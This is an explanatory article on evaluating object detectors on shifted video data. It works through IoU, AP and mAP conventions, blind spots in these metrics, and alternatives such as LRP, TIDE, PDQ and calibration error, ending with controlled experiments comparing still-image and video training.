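# How reliable object detectors are on unfamiliar video, and how to report mean average precision

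## What a detector outputs, how mAP is computed, and what a shift is

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns labelled boxes around the things in it. On video, it usually processes one frame at a time. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) describes the task in a self-driving car as classifying and locating road users frame by frame. Security cameras, wildlife cameras and orchard robots use the same kind of model. Researchers mostly summarize a detector's quality with one number, mean average precision (mAP), which they measure on a fixed set of images that people have annotated. Someone who wants to use the detector with a particular camera needs to know how well it will work on that camera's video, but the training and test images may include none from that camera.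 How useful mAP is for judging this depends on how it is computed and how the video differs from the test set.

### Boxes, scores and matches

Each detection consists of a box, a class name and a confidence score. Most formats store the box as the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, but YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, uses the centre, width and height as fractions of the image size (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*). The confidence score is used to rank the detections. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is well calibrated, which means that about 80% of its detections with scores near 0.8 are right.

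To grade the output, an evaluation program compares it with the boxes that human annotators drew, the "ground truth". The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$IoU = \frac{area(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{area(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

Here $B_p$ is the predicted box and $B_{gt}$ is the annotated one. Suppose an annotator draws a 100-by-100-pixel box around a bag, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the error is 40 pixels instead, they share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, so the IoU falls to 0.43.

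A detection counts as correct, or a true positive, if this fit meets a threshold, commonly 0.5. At that threshold, the box that is 20 pixels off is a true positive and the box that is 40 pixels off is a false positive. Because no other box matches the bag, the bag also counts as a miss (a false negative). Padilla and colleagues point out that nobody can count true negatives, because an image contains an infinite number of boxes that a detector should not draw. Measures that need true negatives, such as the ROC curve familiar from medical testing, therefore can't be used.

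Crowded scenes need a further rule, since several predicted boxes may fit the same object. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that ran until 2012 and set many of the field's conventions, settled it by going down the detections in order of confidence. In their retrospective, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, give the case of five detections of one object, which count as one correct detection and four false ones. (Padilla and colleagues describe the VOC rule differently, with the match going to the box that has the highest IoU. In their worked example a box with 71% confidence counts as false because one with 54% confidence fits the same object better. The two rules can produce different scores from the same output.)

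Two ratios follow from the counts:

$$Precision = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad Recall = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the real objects that it found. A working system needs an operating threshold, the confidence score above which it raises an alarm or counts a person. Lowering that threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision.

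### Average precision by hand

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance on one class across all confidence thresholds. For example, a detector might return five boxes on a small test set with four real objects. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are true, true, false, true and false.

| Rank | Verdict | True so far | False so far | Precision | Recall | Best precision at this recall or higher |
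|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | true | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | false | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | true | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | false | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Plotting precision against recall produces a zigzag, because each false box pulls precision down and the next true box pushes it up again. Evaluation programs smooth the zigzag by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that recall or beyond, which is the last column of the table. The result is a staircase. Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.50, then 0.75 until recall reaches 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth object, so recall never reaches 1 and the last quarter of the plot contributes nothing. AP is the area under the staircase:

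$$AP = 0.50 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.6875$$

A deployed system operates at only one point on this curve. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that each confidence threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, and that lowering the threshold moves the point towards higher recall. For the toy detector, a threshold just below the second box's score gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50, while one just below the fourth box's score gives 0.75 for both. For this reason some studies report precision and recall at a fixed threshold as well as AP or mAP. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports mAP along with precision, recall and their harmonic mean (the F1 score) at a confidence threshold of 0.05. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, reports precision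 and recall at the operating threshold separately from AP.

### From AP to mAP: the VOC and COCO conventions

A detector with 20 classes has 20 APs, and mAP is their plain average. If the test set contains only the toy class above and one other class with an AP of 0.30, the mAP is 0.49. Each class has the same weight, however many objects it contains.

The two conventions that dominate the literature differ mainly in what else they average. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and one IoU threshold. Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, require an overlap of more than 50% and leave out objects that the annotators marked as "difficult", such as those that a person could identify only from the surroundings. COCO, a larger benchmark with 80 classes and more than 200,000 images, repeats the whole calculation at ten IoU thresholds, 0.50,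 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and averages the results. *HybriDLA* (2025), a paper on document layout, writes this out as a single average over the set of classes $C$ and the set of thresholds $T$:

$$mAP = \frac{1}{|C|\,|T|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{t \in T} AP_{c,t}$$

The toy class shows how much the extra thresholds matter. Suppose its three true boxes have IoUs of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.62, in order of confidence, and its two false boxes lie on empty background. At thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, all three true boxes count and AP is 0.6875, as before. From 0.65 to 0.80, the box with an IoU of 0.62 becomes a false positive and AP drops to 0.50. At 0.85 and 0.90, only the box with an IoU of 0.92 counts and AP is 0.25. At 0.95, no box counts and AP is 0. The COCO average of these ten values is 0.456, compared with 0.6875 at the VOC threshold.

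Published results have gaps of the same size. In the COCO results that Padilla and colleagues reprint, the older detector YOLO v3 scores 57.9 at the single threshold of 0.50 and 33.0 on the ten-threshold average (papers usually multiply the figures by 100). One version of Faster R-CNN from the same period scores 55.5 and 34.7, so which detector ranks higher depends on the convention.

The names for these metrics vary. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses the common labels mAP@50 for the single threshold and mAP@50:95 for the average over ten. COCO's main metric is often called just "AP", and *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that writers on COCO often use AP and mAP interchangeably. Below, mAP means the average over ten thresholds, and mAP50 means the value at the 0.50 threshold alone.

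The way a program measures the area under the curve also varies:

| | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| IoU threshold | 0.50 | average over 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Area under the curve | 11 recall levels until 2009, then the exact area | 101 recall levels |
| Classes | 20 | 80 |
| Detections counted per image | no such cap in the rules | at most 100 in the headline figure |

The VOC organisers dropped the 11-level version because it was too crude to separate methods with low AP. The choice hardly matters on the toy class, where 11 levels give 0.682, the exact area 0.688 and 101 levels 0.691. It matters more in an example from Padilla and colleagues with 24 detections and 15 objects, where 11 levels give 26.84% and the exact area 24.56%. The order of tied detections can also change AP. The two most confident detections in that example, one true and one false, both have a score of 95%, and Padilla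 and colleagues put the true one first. The opposite order would lower the exact area to about 22.3%.

Programs in current use can give the same detector different mAP scores. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), a benchmark that gathers images from many fields, scored the same detectors with pycocotools, the usual COCO program, and with the software of Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions. The small model YOLOv8n scored 54.9 with pycocotools and 57.4 with Ultralytics, and YOLOv8m scored 56.4 and 59.8. The paper attributes most of the gap to how Ultralytics calculates the area under the curve, but calls its investigation preliminary. A reader who compares mAP figures from different programs can mistake a gap of about three points for a better detector.

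### How a camera feed can differ from the test set

All of these figures describe one collection of images. The deployment distribution is the collection a detector will process in use, with its mix of objects, empty frames, weather and lighting. A distribution shift is a difference between the two collections.

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a toolkit that checks datasets, sorts shifts by which part of a probability formula has changed. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the correct answer, which for a detector means the full set of boxes and labels that an annotator would draw. Then

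$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

and any of these factors can differ between the training images and the feed.

**The images change.** At dusk, a car park camera produces darker and noisier frames than the daylight training images. An annotator who can make out a person at dusk still draws the same box as at noon, so the correct answers don't change. In the formula, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. This is called covariate shift. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog.

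**The frequency of objects changes.** This is label shift, a change in $P(Y)$. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people in view and draws one false box per 100 frames in any setting. In a busy lobby with one person per frame, 10,000 frames yield 9,000 true boxes and 100 false ones, so precision is 99%. In a corridor where a person appears in only 10 of 10,000 frames, the detector yields 9 true boxes and 100 false ones, so precision falls to 8%. Recall is still 90%, and the detector behaves the same way on any given kind of frame.

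**What counts as an object changes.** The VOC rules, for example, call for a box around the visible part of an object. Suppose a site's annotators instead draw a box around the whole person, including the part hidden behind a reception desk. If 40% of the person's body is visible, a detector that follows the VOC rule perfectly has an IoU of about 0.4 with the new box. The evaluation program therefore records a false positive and a miss, even though the image is the same. DataEval lists changed labelling standards under concept drift, in which $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same. A site creates the same problem if it stops counting people on posters or starts counting mopeds as motorbikes.

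These shifts occur together in real feeds. Nightfall darkens the corridor and empties it, and may also leave annotators unsure whether to draw a box around a grey shape. Distinguishing the shifts is still useful because their remedies differ. More night-time training images may improve detection at dusk, but they won't resolve a disagreement about where a person's box should end.

### What the operator knows about the feed

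How much anyone can say about a shift depends on what they have from the camera itself.

In the best case, somebody has recorded and annotated frames from the camera. Precision, recall and AP on those frames then come from the same counting as above, and mAP on some other test set hardly matters. The sample may still be too small, or it may no longer resemble the feed next month, because seasons change (a week annotated in June contains no snow) and sensors age.

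More often the operator has hours of video from a known feed but no ground truth, so they cannot count misses or false boxes directly. They can still use software to compare the new images with the training images. DataEval has tests for whether a whole batch has drifted and scores for how unusual a single image is. These comparisons can detect a change in lighting such as dusk, but not a new labelling rule, which leaves the images unchanged. They also cannot show whether a difference hurts the detector. DataEval has another test based on the model's own uncertainty, which is not triggered by harmless changes but misses errors the model makes with high confidence. How much accuracy the detector has lost, if any, remains unknown.

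The hardest case is a feed that nobody has seen yet, which is what developers who publish a detector and vendors who sell one to many sites usually face. With no frames to label or compare, they don't know the kind or size of the shift. Their only evidence is how detectors have performed elsewhere, for instance on cameras kept out of training.

The mAP reported for a detector usually comes from a random part of the developer's own dataset, set aside before training, rather than from any of these situations. PASCAL VOC, for example, put half of its images into training and validation and half into testing, with roughly equal distributions of images and objects by class. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, since every entrant is tested fairly on the same images. But the division keeps the shift close to zero by design, so the score estimates performance on more images from the same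 source and doesn't measure the effect of a shift, which an operator needs to know.

The training and test halves both inherit the peculiarities of their source. The VOC organisers took their images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and searched for objects such as buses and dining tables until each class had enough examples, so the class frequencies in the test half reflect that search and not any street or room. They also barred entrants from training on Flickr images, and asked anyone who already had some to submit them for a check against the test set. A small team that scrapes its own dataset from the web seldom has anyone to run that check, so the same photograph can end up in both halves.

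A random split is a poor test even when the video comes from the right camera. Frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector is tested on people and backgrounds that were effectively in its training data. Both sets also cover the same days, so a detector can score well and still fail in weather those days didn't include, such as fog.

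## What the mAP formula leaves out

Better test images would solve only part of this problem. Even on images from the right camera, mAP discards information that an operator needs, including how high the confidence scores are and how many false alarms the detector raises in a quiet hour. These losses follow from the definition of mAP, and short worked examples show how large they can be. The examples assume the annotators' boxes are correct, although real test labels contain errors.

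### Scores count only as a ranking

AP uses confidence scores only to put the detections in order. Suppose the five boxes of the toy class in the previous section (true, true, false, true, false) have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. With an operating threshold of 0.5, the system acts on all five and finds three of the four objects. Now suppose a new camera with a worse lens reduces every score to a tenth of its value, between 0.060 and 0.095. The order hasn't changed, so AP is still 0.6875, but the system detects nothing because no box reaches the threshold.

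AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values, which Oksuz and colleagues list among its defects in their 2018 paper. A uniform drop in scores would therefore leave AP unchanged, but real shifts are seldom uniform. AP pools the detections from all test images into one ranking per class, so if scores fell at night but not by day, correct night-time boxes would drop below false daytime ones and AP would fall.

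AP doesn't help in choosing the score threshold either. Extra low-scoring boxes can increase the area under the smoothed curve but never reduce it. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) plots AP against the threshold for five detectors on COCO images, and AP is highest at a threshold of zero for all five. That setting is impractical for a live alarm because the operator would see far too many boxes with scores near zero.

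### Empty frames and repeated frames

As the corridor example in the previous section showed, precision falls when most frames are empty. With recall $r$, $d$ objects per frame and $f$ false boxes per frame,

$$Precision = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + f}$$

Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects and draws an average of 0.1 false boxes per frame. Its precision is 90% if the video has 1,000 frames, but about 8% if the same number of objects is spread over 100,000 frames. To keep 90% precision on the longer video, it could draw only one false box per 1,000 frames, a hundredth of its actual rate. At one frame per second, 0.1 false boxes per frame is 360 an hour.

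How much false boxes lower AP depends on their scores. If they are spread evenly among the true boxes in the ranking, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.81 on the shorter video to 0.07 on the longer one. If every false box scores below every true one, AP is 0.90 on both. Most detectors fall between these two cases, and the few false boxes with high scores lower AP the most. A mistake that occurs once per 1,000 frames may appear once in a small test set and 100 times in the longer video. Benchmarks contain few empty frames because their makers usually search for pictures of objects, as the VOC organisers did on Flickr.

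Video also distorts recall, because mAP counts an object again in every frame. If one person is in view for 900 frames and ten others for ten frames each, a detector that finds only the first person, in every frame, has 90% recall but misses ten of the eleven people. *Zephyron* plans to supplement the usual metrics with event recall, which counts each encounter with an object once, however many frames it lasts. The plan also requires a definition of a timely detection before testing starts.

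### Averages over classes

mAP gives every class equal weight, so one class can collapse without changing it much. If ten classes each have an AP of 0.60 and one falls to 0.10, mAP drops from 0.60 to 0.55. A gain of 0.056 in each of the other nine would cancel the loss. With COCO's 80 classes, the same collapse would lower mAP only to 0.594, a smaller change than the roughly three-point difference there can be between two evaluation programs. If the failed class is "person" and the camera is there to detect people, the detector is useless for that purpose even though its mAP has barely changed.

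mAP gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Oksuz and colleagues note that the 2017 COCO validation set contains only nine toasters. Those nine toasters count as much towards mAP as all the people in the set.

The COCO program also leaves out of the average any class that has no annotated objects in the test images. In a nearly verbatim copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the program first fills its table of precisions with −1. It skips the classes without annotated objects, so their entries stay at −1, and at the end it averages only the entries above −1. The *cocoeval mp* evaluation module in MMDetection, another detection toolkit, has the same final step.

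False alarms for an absent class therefore cost nothing. Suppose a detector has two classes, with an AP of 0.70 for people and 0.30 for cars. On a street camera that sees both, mAP is 0.50. On an indoor camera that sees only people, mAP is 0.70, even if the detector draws 1,000 false "car" boxes around filing cabinets. If one real car then appears through a window and ranks below all the cabinets, the AP for cars becomes about 0.001 and mAP falls to 0.35. (Once a class has at least one object anywhere in the test images, its false alarms count on every image.)

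So comparing mAP between two feeds may mean comparing averages over different lists of classes. In the extreme case, someone tests a detector only on empty frames, which is a reasonable way to measure how often it raises false alarms. The program then returns an mAP of −1 whether the detector draws no boxes or thousands.

### Three detectors with the same AP

Even within one class, very different detectors can have the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues (2018) show this with three hypothetical detectors on one image, each with an AP of 0.5. One finds half of the objects and draws no false boxes, so its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and zero beyond. Another finds every object but draws a near-duplicate beside each correct box, so its precision is 0.5 at every level of recall. The third detector's precision falls from high to low as recall increases.

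These differences matter to anyone who acts on the output. A warehouse that needs an alarm for every intruder can't use a detector that misses half of them. But if a guard has to drive out for each alarm, the owner may prefer the detector that misses half the intruders to one where half of the boxes are false.

AP also contains little information about how well the boxes fit. At a threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as a perfect one. COCO's ten thresholds distinguish more levels of fit, but boxes with IoUs of 0.51 and 0.54 still count the same, as do boxes with IoUs of 0.96 and 1.00.

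### Localisation Recall Precision error

Oksuz and colleagues proposed Localisation Recall Precision (LRP) error as a replacement. It applies to the boxes above one chosen confidence threshold. With $\tau$ as the IoU threshold for a match, usually 0.5,

$$LRP = \frac{1}{TP + FP + FN}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{TP}\frac{1 - IoU_i}{1-\tau} + FP + FN\right)$$

In Localization Recall Precision (LRP), every false box and every miss counts as an error of 1. A correct box counts as an error between 0, for a perfect fit, and 1, for a fit that only just meets the overlap threshold. LRP is the average of these errors, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. "Optimal LRP" is the lowest value across all confidence thresholds, and the confidence threshold that produces it is the suggested operating threshold for the class.

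For the toy class, with IoUs of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.62 for the three true boxes, the calculation looks like this:

| Boxes kept | TP | FP | FN | Cost of loose boxes | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.717 |

Optimal LRP is 0.635, at a threshold that keeps two boxes and misses half of the objects. Keeping four boxes finds a third object but adds one false alarm, which many operators would accept. LRP is higher with four boxes because the formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, and because the third true box is a loose fit. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020), which extends the work, says that users can change these weights to suit an application.

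The single LRP number can also be the same for detectors that AP fails to separate. If all the correct boxes fit almost perfectly, the detector with duplicates and the detector that misses half of the objects both have an LRP of 0.50. They differ in the components of LRP, which are the false-positive rate (1 − precision), the miss rate (1 − recall) and the average localisation error of the correct boxes. The detector with duplicates has a false-positive rate of 0.50 and a miss rate of 0, while the other has a false-positive rate of 0 and a miss rate of 0.50.

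In the 2018 experiments on COCO, the best threshold varied considerably between classes and between detectors. The researchers also built a simple video detector and found that separate thresholds for each class worked better than one general threshold. But finding these thresholds requires labelled images, and they may not suit another camera. Like AP, Optimal LRP also doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. If the new camera multiplies every score by 0.1, the minimum LRP is still 0.635, at a threshold one-tenth as high. The failure appears only if the evaluator keeps the deployed threshold of 0.5, at which the detector misses all four objects and LRP is 1.

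### TIDE: which errors cost the most

LRP separates misses from false boxes but doesn't give their causes. A false box might have the wrong class name, or it might be a bad fit around a real object. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort the errors into six types. With their default settings, the definitions are:

| Error | What happened | Simulated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Correct the class name |
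| Localisation | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | Good fit, but a higher-scoring box already matched the object | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed object | No box found it, and no classification or localisation error explains the miss | Remove the object from the count |

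To measure how much an error type matters, the program repairs all errors of that type and recalculates AP:

$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

Here $AP_o$ is the AP after the repair. Each repair starts from the detector's original output. COCO's analysis tool instead adds each repair to the earlier ones. Bolya and colleagues criticise this because it exaggerates whichever error type is repaired last.

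Suppose that in the toy class the false box in third place lies on background, and the false box in fifth place overlaps the undetected fourth object with an IoU of 0.4, which makes it a localisation error. Deleting the background box first raises AP from 0.6875 to 0.75, a gain of 0.0625. If the program instead starts by moving the fifth box onto its object, AP rises to 0.90, and deleting the background box then raises it to 1, a gain of 0.10. The same background error therefore appears to lower AP by 60% more when the program repairs it second. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of two repairs for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, the apparent share of background errors shrank drastically.

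This breakdown lets users weigh errors by their own needs. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct a loose box by hand, with a robot gripper, where a small error in position can make the grasp fail. The labels are a less reliable guide to what went wrong inside the model. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed objects through the internal stages of detectors and found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation mostly came from the part of the model that assigns classes. A developer who improved the box-fitting part because of a high localisation figure would often be working on the wrong component.

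Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. mAP mixes these stages together, so an improvement in one can hide a failure in another. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors under distribution shift, recommends testing the stages directly by measuring the share of real objects that the proposals cover, the accuracy of the classifier when it receives the true boxes, the average position error of correct detections, and the calibration error. The first measurement is especially informative because a better classifier cannot recover a person in a new camera's images if the detector proposes no region around that person.

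### Probability-based detection quality

AP, LRP and TIDE treat the position of each predicted box as exact. Some detectors instead output a probability for every class and a blurred box that represents uncertainty about where the edges are. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) introduced probability-based detection quality (PDQ) to score these outputs.

PDQ gives each pair of a detection and a real object two scores. Label quality, $Q_L$, is the probability that the detector assigned to the object's true class, whether or not that class came first. Spatial quality, $Q_S$, compares the blurred box with the object's pixels. As *Stochastic-YOLO* (2020) explains, it reaches 1 when the detector gives a probability of 1 to every pixel of the object and 0 to the background. The pair's score is the geometric mean of the two, and the total is an average over correct boxes, false boxes and misses:

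$$pPDQ = \sqrt{Q_S\,Q_L} \qquad PDQ = \frac{1}{TP + FP + FN}\sum_{i=1}^{TP} pPDQ_i$$

The program applies no IoU threshold. It pairs detections with objects to maximize the total score and counts any pair scoring above zero as a true positive.

PDQ does change when the camera lowers every score. A detection with a label quality of 0.8 and a spatial quality of 0.5 has a pair score of 0.63. If the label quality falls to 0.08, the pair score falls to 0.20, although the ranking of the boxes is unchanged. However, a false box counts fully against the detector even if its score is very low, so a team has to decide which boxes to discard before it computes PDQ. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) started with a low PDQ and raised it with simple post-processing, but acknowledged that these steps did not solve the problem of adapting detectors to express uncertainty.

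The data requirements are a bigger obstacle for most users. Oksuz and colleagues (2020) point out that PDQ needs a detector with probabilistic output and an outline of each object's pixels, which detection datasets don't normally provide. A team with an off-the-shelf detector and a few hundred annotated boxes has neither the probabilistic output nor the outlines.

### Calibration error and the dispute over measuring it

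Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and correctness directly. The usual version for detectors is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The evaluator sorts detections into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its boxes that are correct:

$$D\text{-}ECE = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\,\overline{score}_j - precision_j\,\right|$$

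Here $n_j$ is the number of detections in bin $j$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose 60 detections have scores close to 0.9 and 45 of them are correct, while 40 have scores close to 0.4 and 20 of them are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. If the new camera multiplies the scores by 0.1, the gaps grow to 0.66 and 0.46, and D-ECE rises to 0.58 while AP stays the same.

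*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) recommends grouping detections by box position and size as well as by score. This can reveal when a detector's scores are right on average but too high for small, distant people.

Two detectors can have the same AP but differ in calibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that RetinaNet and FCOS, two common detectors, had equal AP on medium-sized objects in COCO, but FCOS was better calibrated. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because D-ECE doesn't count missed objects. A detector that finds one object out of 1,000 and gives it a score of 1 is perfectly calibrated under D-ECE.

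Kuzucu and colleagues criticized the common practice of reporting D-ECE for boxes that score above 0.30 next to an AP that covers up to 100 boxes per image, because the two numbers were computed from different sets of detections. On the dim camera in the example, no box would score above 0.30, so there would be no detections from which to compute D-ECE.

The ranking of methods also depended on the fixed cut-off. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, and one of them had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, which calibrates a detector during training, came first only at 0.30. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment of the scores after training, did much better than Cal-DETR at every other cut-off they tried.

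For new cameras, the most relevant result is about which images are used to adjust the scores. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector trained on COCO, using isotonic regression, which learns a rising curve from raw score to observed correctness. They fitted the curve once on held-out COCO images and once on images from Objects365, another large dataset, and tested both versions on COCO. D-ECE and AP are both multiplied by 100 here.

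| Method | Images used to fit the curve | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, unadjusted | none | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | none | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

A curve fitted on data from the right source nearly eliminated the error, while one from the wrong source made the scores worse than leaving them unadjusted. Earlier papers had fitted their simple baselines on a different dataset from the one they tested on, which made training-time methods look better. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023), for example, reported that a training-time method beat strong baselines on both familiar data and data from other sources. Such claims now need a comparison with a properly fitted curve.

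Weak training of the detectors had a similar effect. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8 and Cal-DETR had 8.4 under the usual training recipe. With longer training on larger images, D-ECE fell to 2.9 for Deformable DETR and 4.0 for Cal-DETR, making the ordinary detector the better calibrated of the two.

Kuzucu and colleagues also object to what D-ECE rewards. It is lowest when every correct box scores 1 and every false box scores 0, so a well-calibrated score contains no information about fit. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, had already criticised calibration metrics that don't consider both class and position. Their alternative compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of correct boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues simplify this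 so that the score should match the IoU itself:

$$LaECE_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j^c}{n^c}\,\left|\,\overline{score}_j^{\,c} - \overline{IoU}_j^{\,c}\right|$$

The outer sum runs over the $K$ classes. A box that touches no object has an IoU of 0, and a box with an IoU of 0.48 should score 0.48, whereas under D-ECE with the usual threshold its ideal score is 0. Matching the score to IoU suits a robot whose actions depend on how accurate a box's edges are. It suits an alarm less well, because an average IoU of 0.5 may come from loose boxes around real people or from an equal mix of perfect boxes and false alarms.

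Training-time methods are still disputed. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies tiny people in infrared drone images, accepts the critique but argues that adjustment after training can't repair a bad definition of a correct box. When a person is only a few pixels wide, a small shift in the box can turn a match into a miss under IoU, and a detector trained on that definition learns from misleading labels. The paper replaces IoU with a distance measure that doesn't depend on object size.

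### The case for keeping mAP

AP's insensitivity to the size of the scores is also its main advantage. The developer of a detector usually doesn't know whether a future user will care more about misses or false alarms, and AP covers every threshold, so the developer doesn't have to guess. AP also allows a fair comparison of detectors whose scores run on different scales. At a fixed threshold, a detector may win only because its scale happens to suit that threshold, as with the one that went from worst to best in D-ECE between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70.

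A detector's ranking is harder to repair than the scale of its scores. On the dim camera, dividing the threshold by ten brings back every lost detection. But if a detector ranks shadows above people, every threshold low enough to keep the people also keeps the shadows. AP measures how well a detector ranks real objects first across the whole range of recall. In the experiment with isotonic regression, the calibration error fell from 12.8 to 1.3 while AP stayed at 44.1. It makes sense for a researcher choosing between designs to compare their ranking and adjust the scores later.

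The other large benefit is comparability. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, reports the standard COCO figures: mAP, AP at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75, separate values for small, medium and large objects, and average recall. Anyone who works with detectors knows what these mean and can run the same program on another model. The comparison is fair only on the same images with the same program, but no rival measure has nearly as many published results.

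Some researchers also value mAP for its clarity. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses mAP50 as its main metric, citing its clarity and interpretability and the difficulty of finding exact box edges in fog. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) likewise describes mAP as a single, interpretable measure. Bolya and colleagues complain about its complexity but grant that it sums up a model succinctly. mAP is concise but less interpretable than these papers suggest, because an AP of 0.5 may mean that the detector missed half of the objects or that half of its boxes are false.

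Several of the limits above apply to averages and test sets in general, so a different formula wouldn't remove them. Optimal LRP is also averaged over classes, so it can hide a collapse in one class as easily as mAP can. Every measure here counts false boxes only on the frames in the test set. For the detector that finds 900 of 1,000 objects, LRP with perfectly fitting boxes would be 0.18 on the 1,000 frames and 0.92 on the 100,000, but only an evaluator who included the empty frames would see the second figure. The COCO program already calculates AP for each class, so a team can reveal a collapsed class by publishing those values.

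The defence is weakest for an operator with a new camera and no labels. Lowering the threshold or refitting the scores is easy, but the operator has to know that the scores have shifted and by how much. Borrowing labelled images from elsewhere is risky because it can make calibration worse. The curve fitted on Objects365 raised the calibration error from 12.8 to 14.2 and left AP unchanged at 44.1.

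## Controlled experiments that change one factor at a time

Shifts tend to occur together on a real camera, so an operator who sees a detector fail can't easily tell which one caused the failure. To separate their effects, researchers change one property of the training or test images, keep the others as constant as they can, and measure how the detector's results change.

### Still images and video frames

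Many detectors are trained on photographs and then used on video. In *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection*, Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid (2015) investigated why this lowers accuracy. They took ten classes of moving objects, such as cars, dogs and trains, from PASCAL VOC 2007 (stills) and YouTube-Objects (video), and cut each training set to 3,907 objects. They then trained the same detector on each set and tested both versions on new stills and on frames from new videos.

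The comparison used two detectors. The Deformable Part Model (DPM) matches templates of an object and its parts, and R-CNN classifies candidate regions using features from a neural network.

The first experiment removed the difference in box accuracy. Software that separates moving objects from the background had drawn the video boxes, and only 24.0% of the boxes from the older of two programs had an IoU above 0.5 with the real object. With those boxes, the video-trained detectors scored below the still-trained ones on still images, by 15.7 mAP50 points for DPM and 27.3 for R-CNN. Hand-drawn boxes reduced the gaps to 11.8 and 18.5 points. On video frames, the video-trained detectors scored higher, by 5.9 and 3.6 points.

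The next difference was appearance diversity. The researchers grouped near-identical views of the same object and found that 97% of the still samples were unique, but about half of the video samples were repeats. They kept one sample from each group and cut both sets to 2,201 objects. The performance of the video-trained detectors barely changed, so the repeats had added almost nothing to their training. A team that labels thousands of frames from a few clips therefore gets far fewer distinct examples than frames, and Kalogeiton and colleagues recommend taking very few frames from each shot of many different videos.

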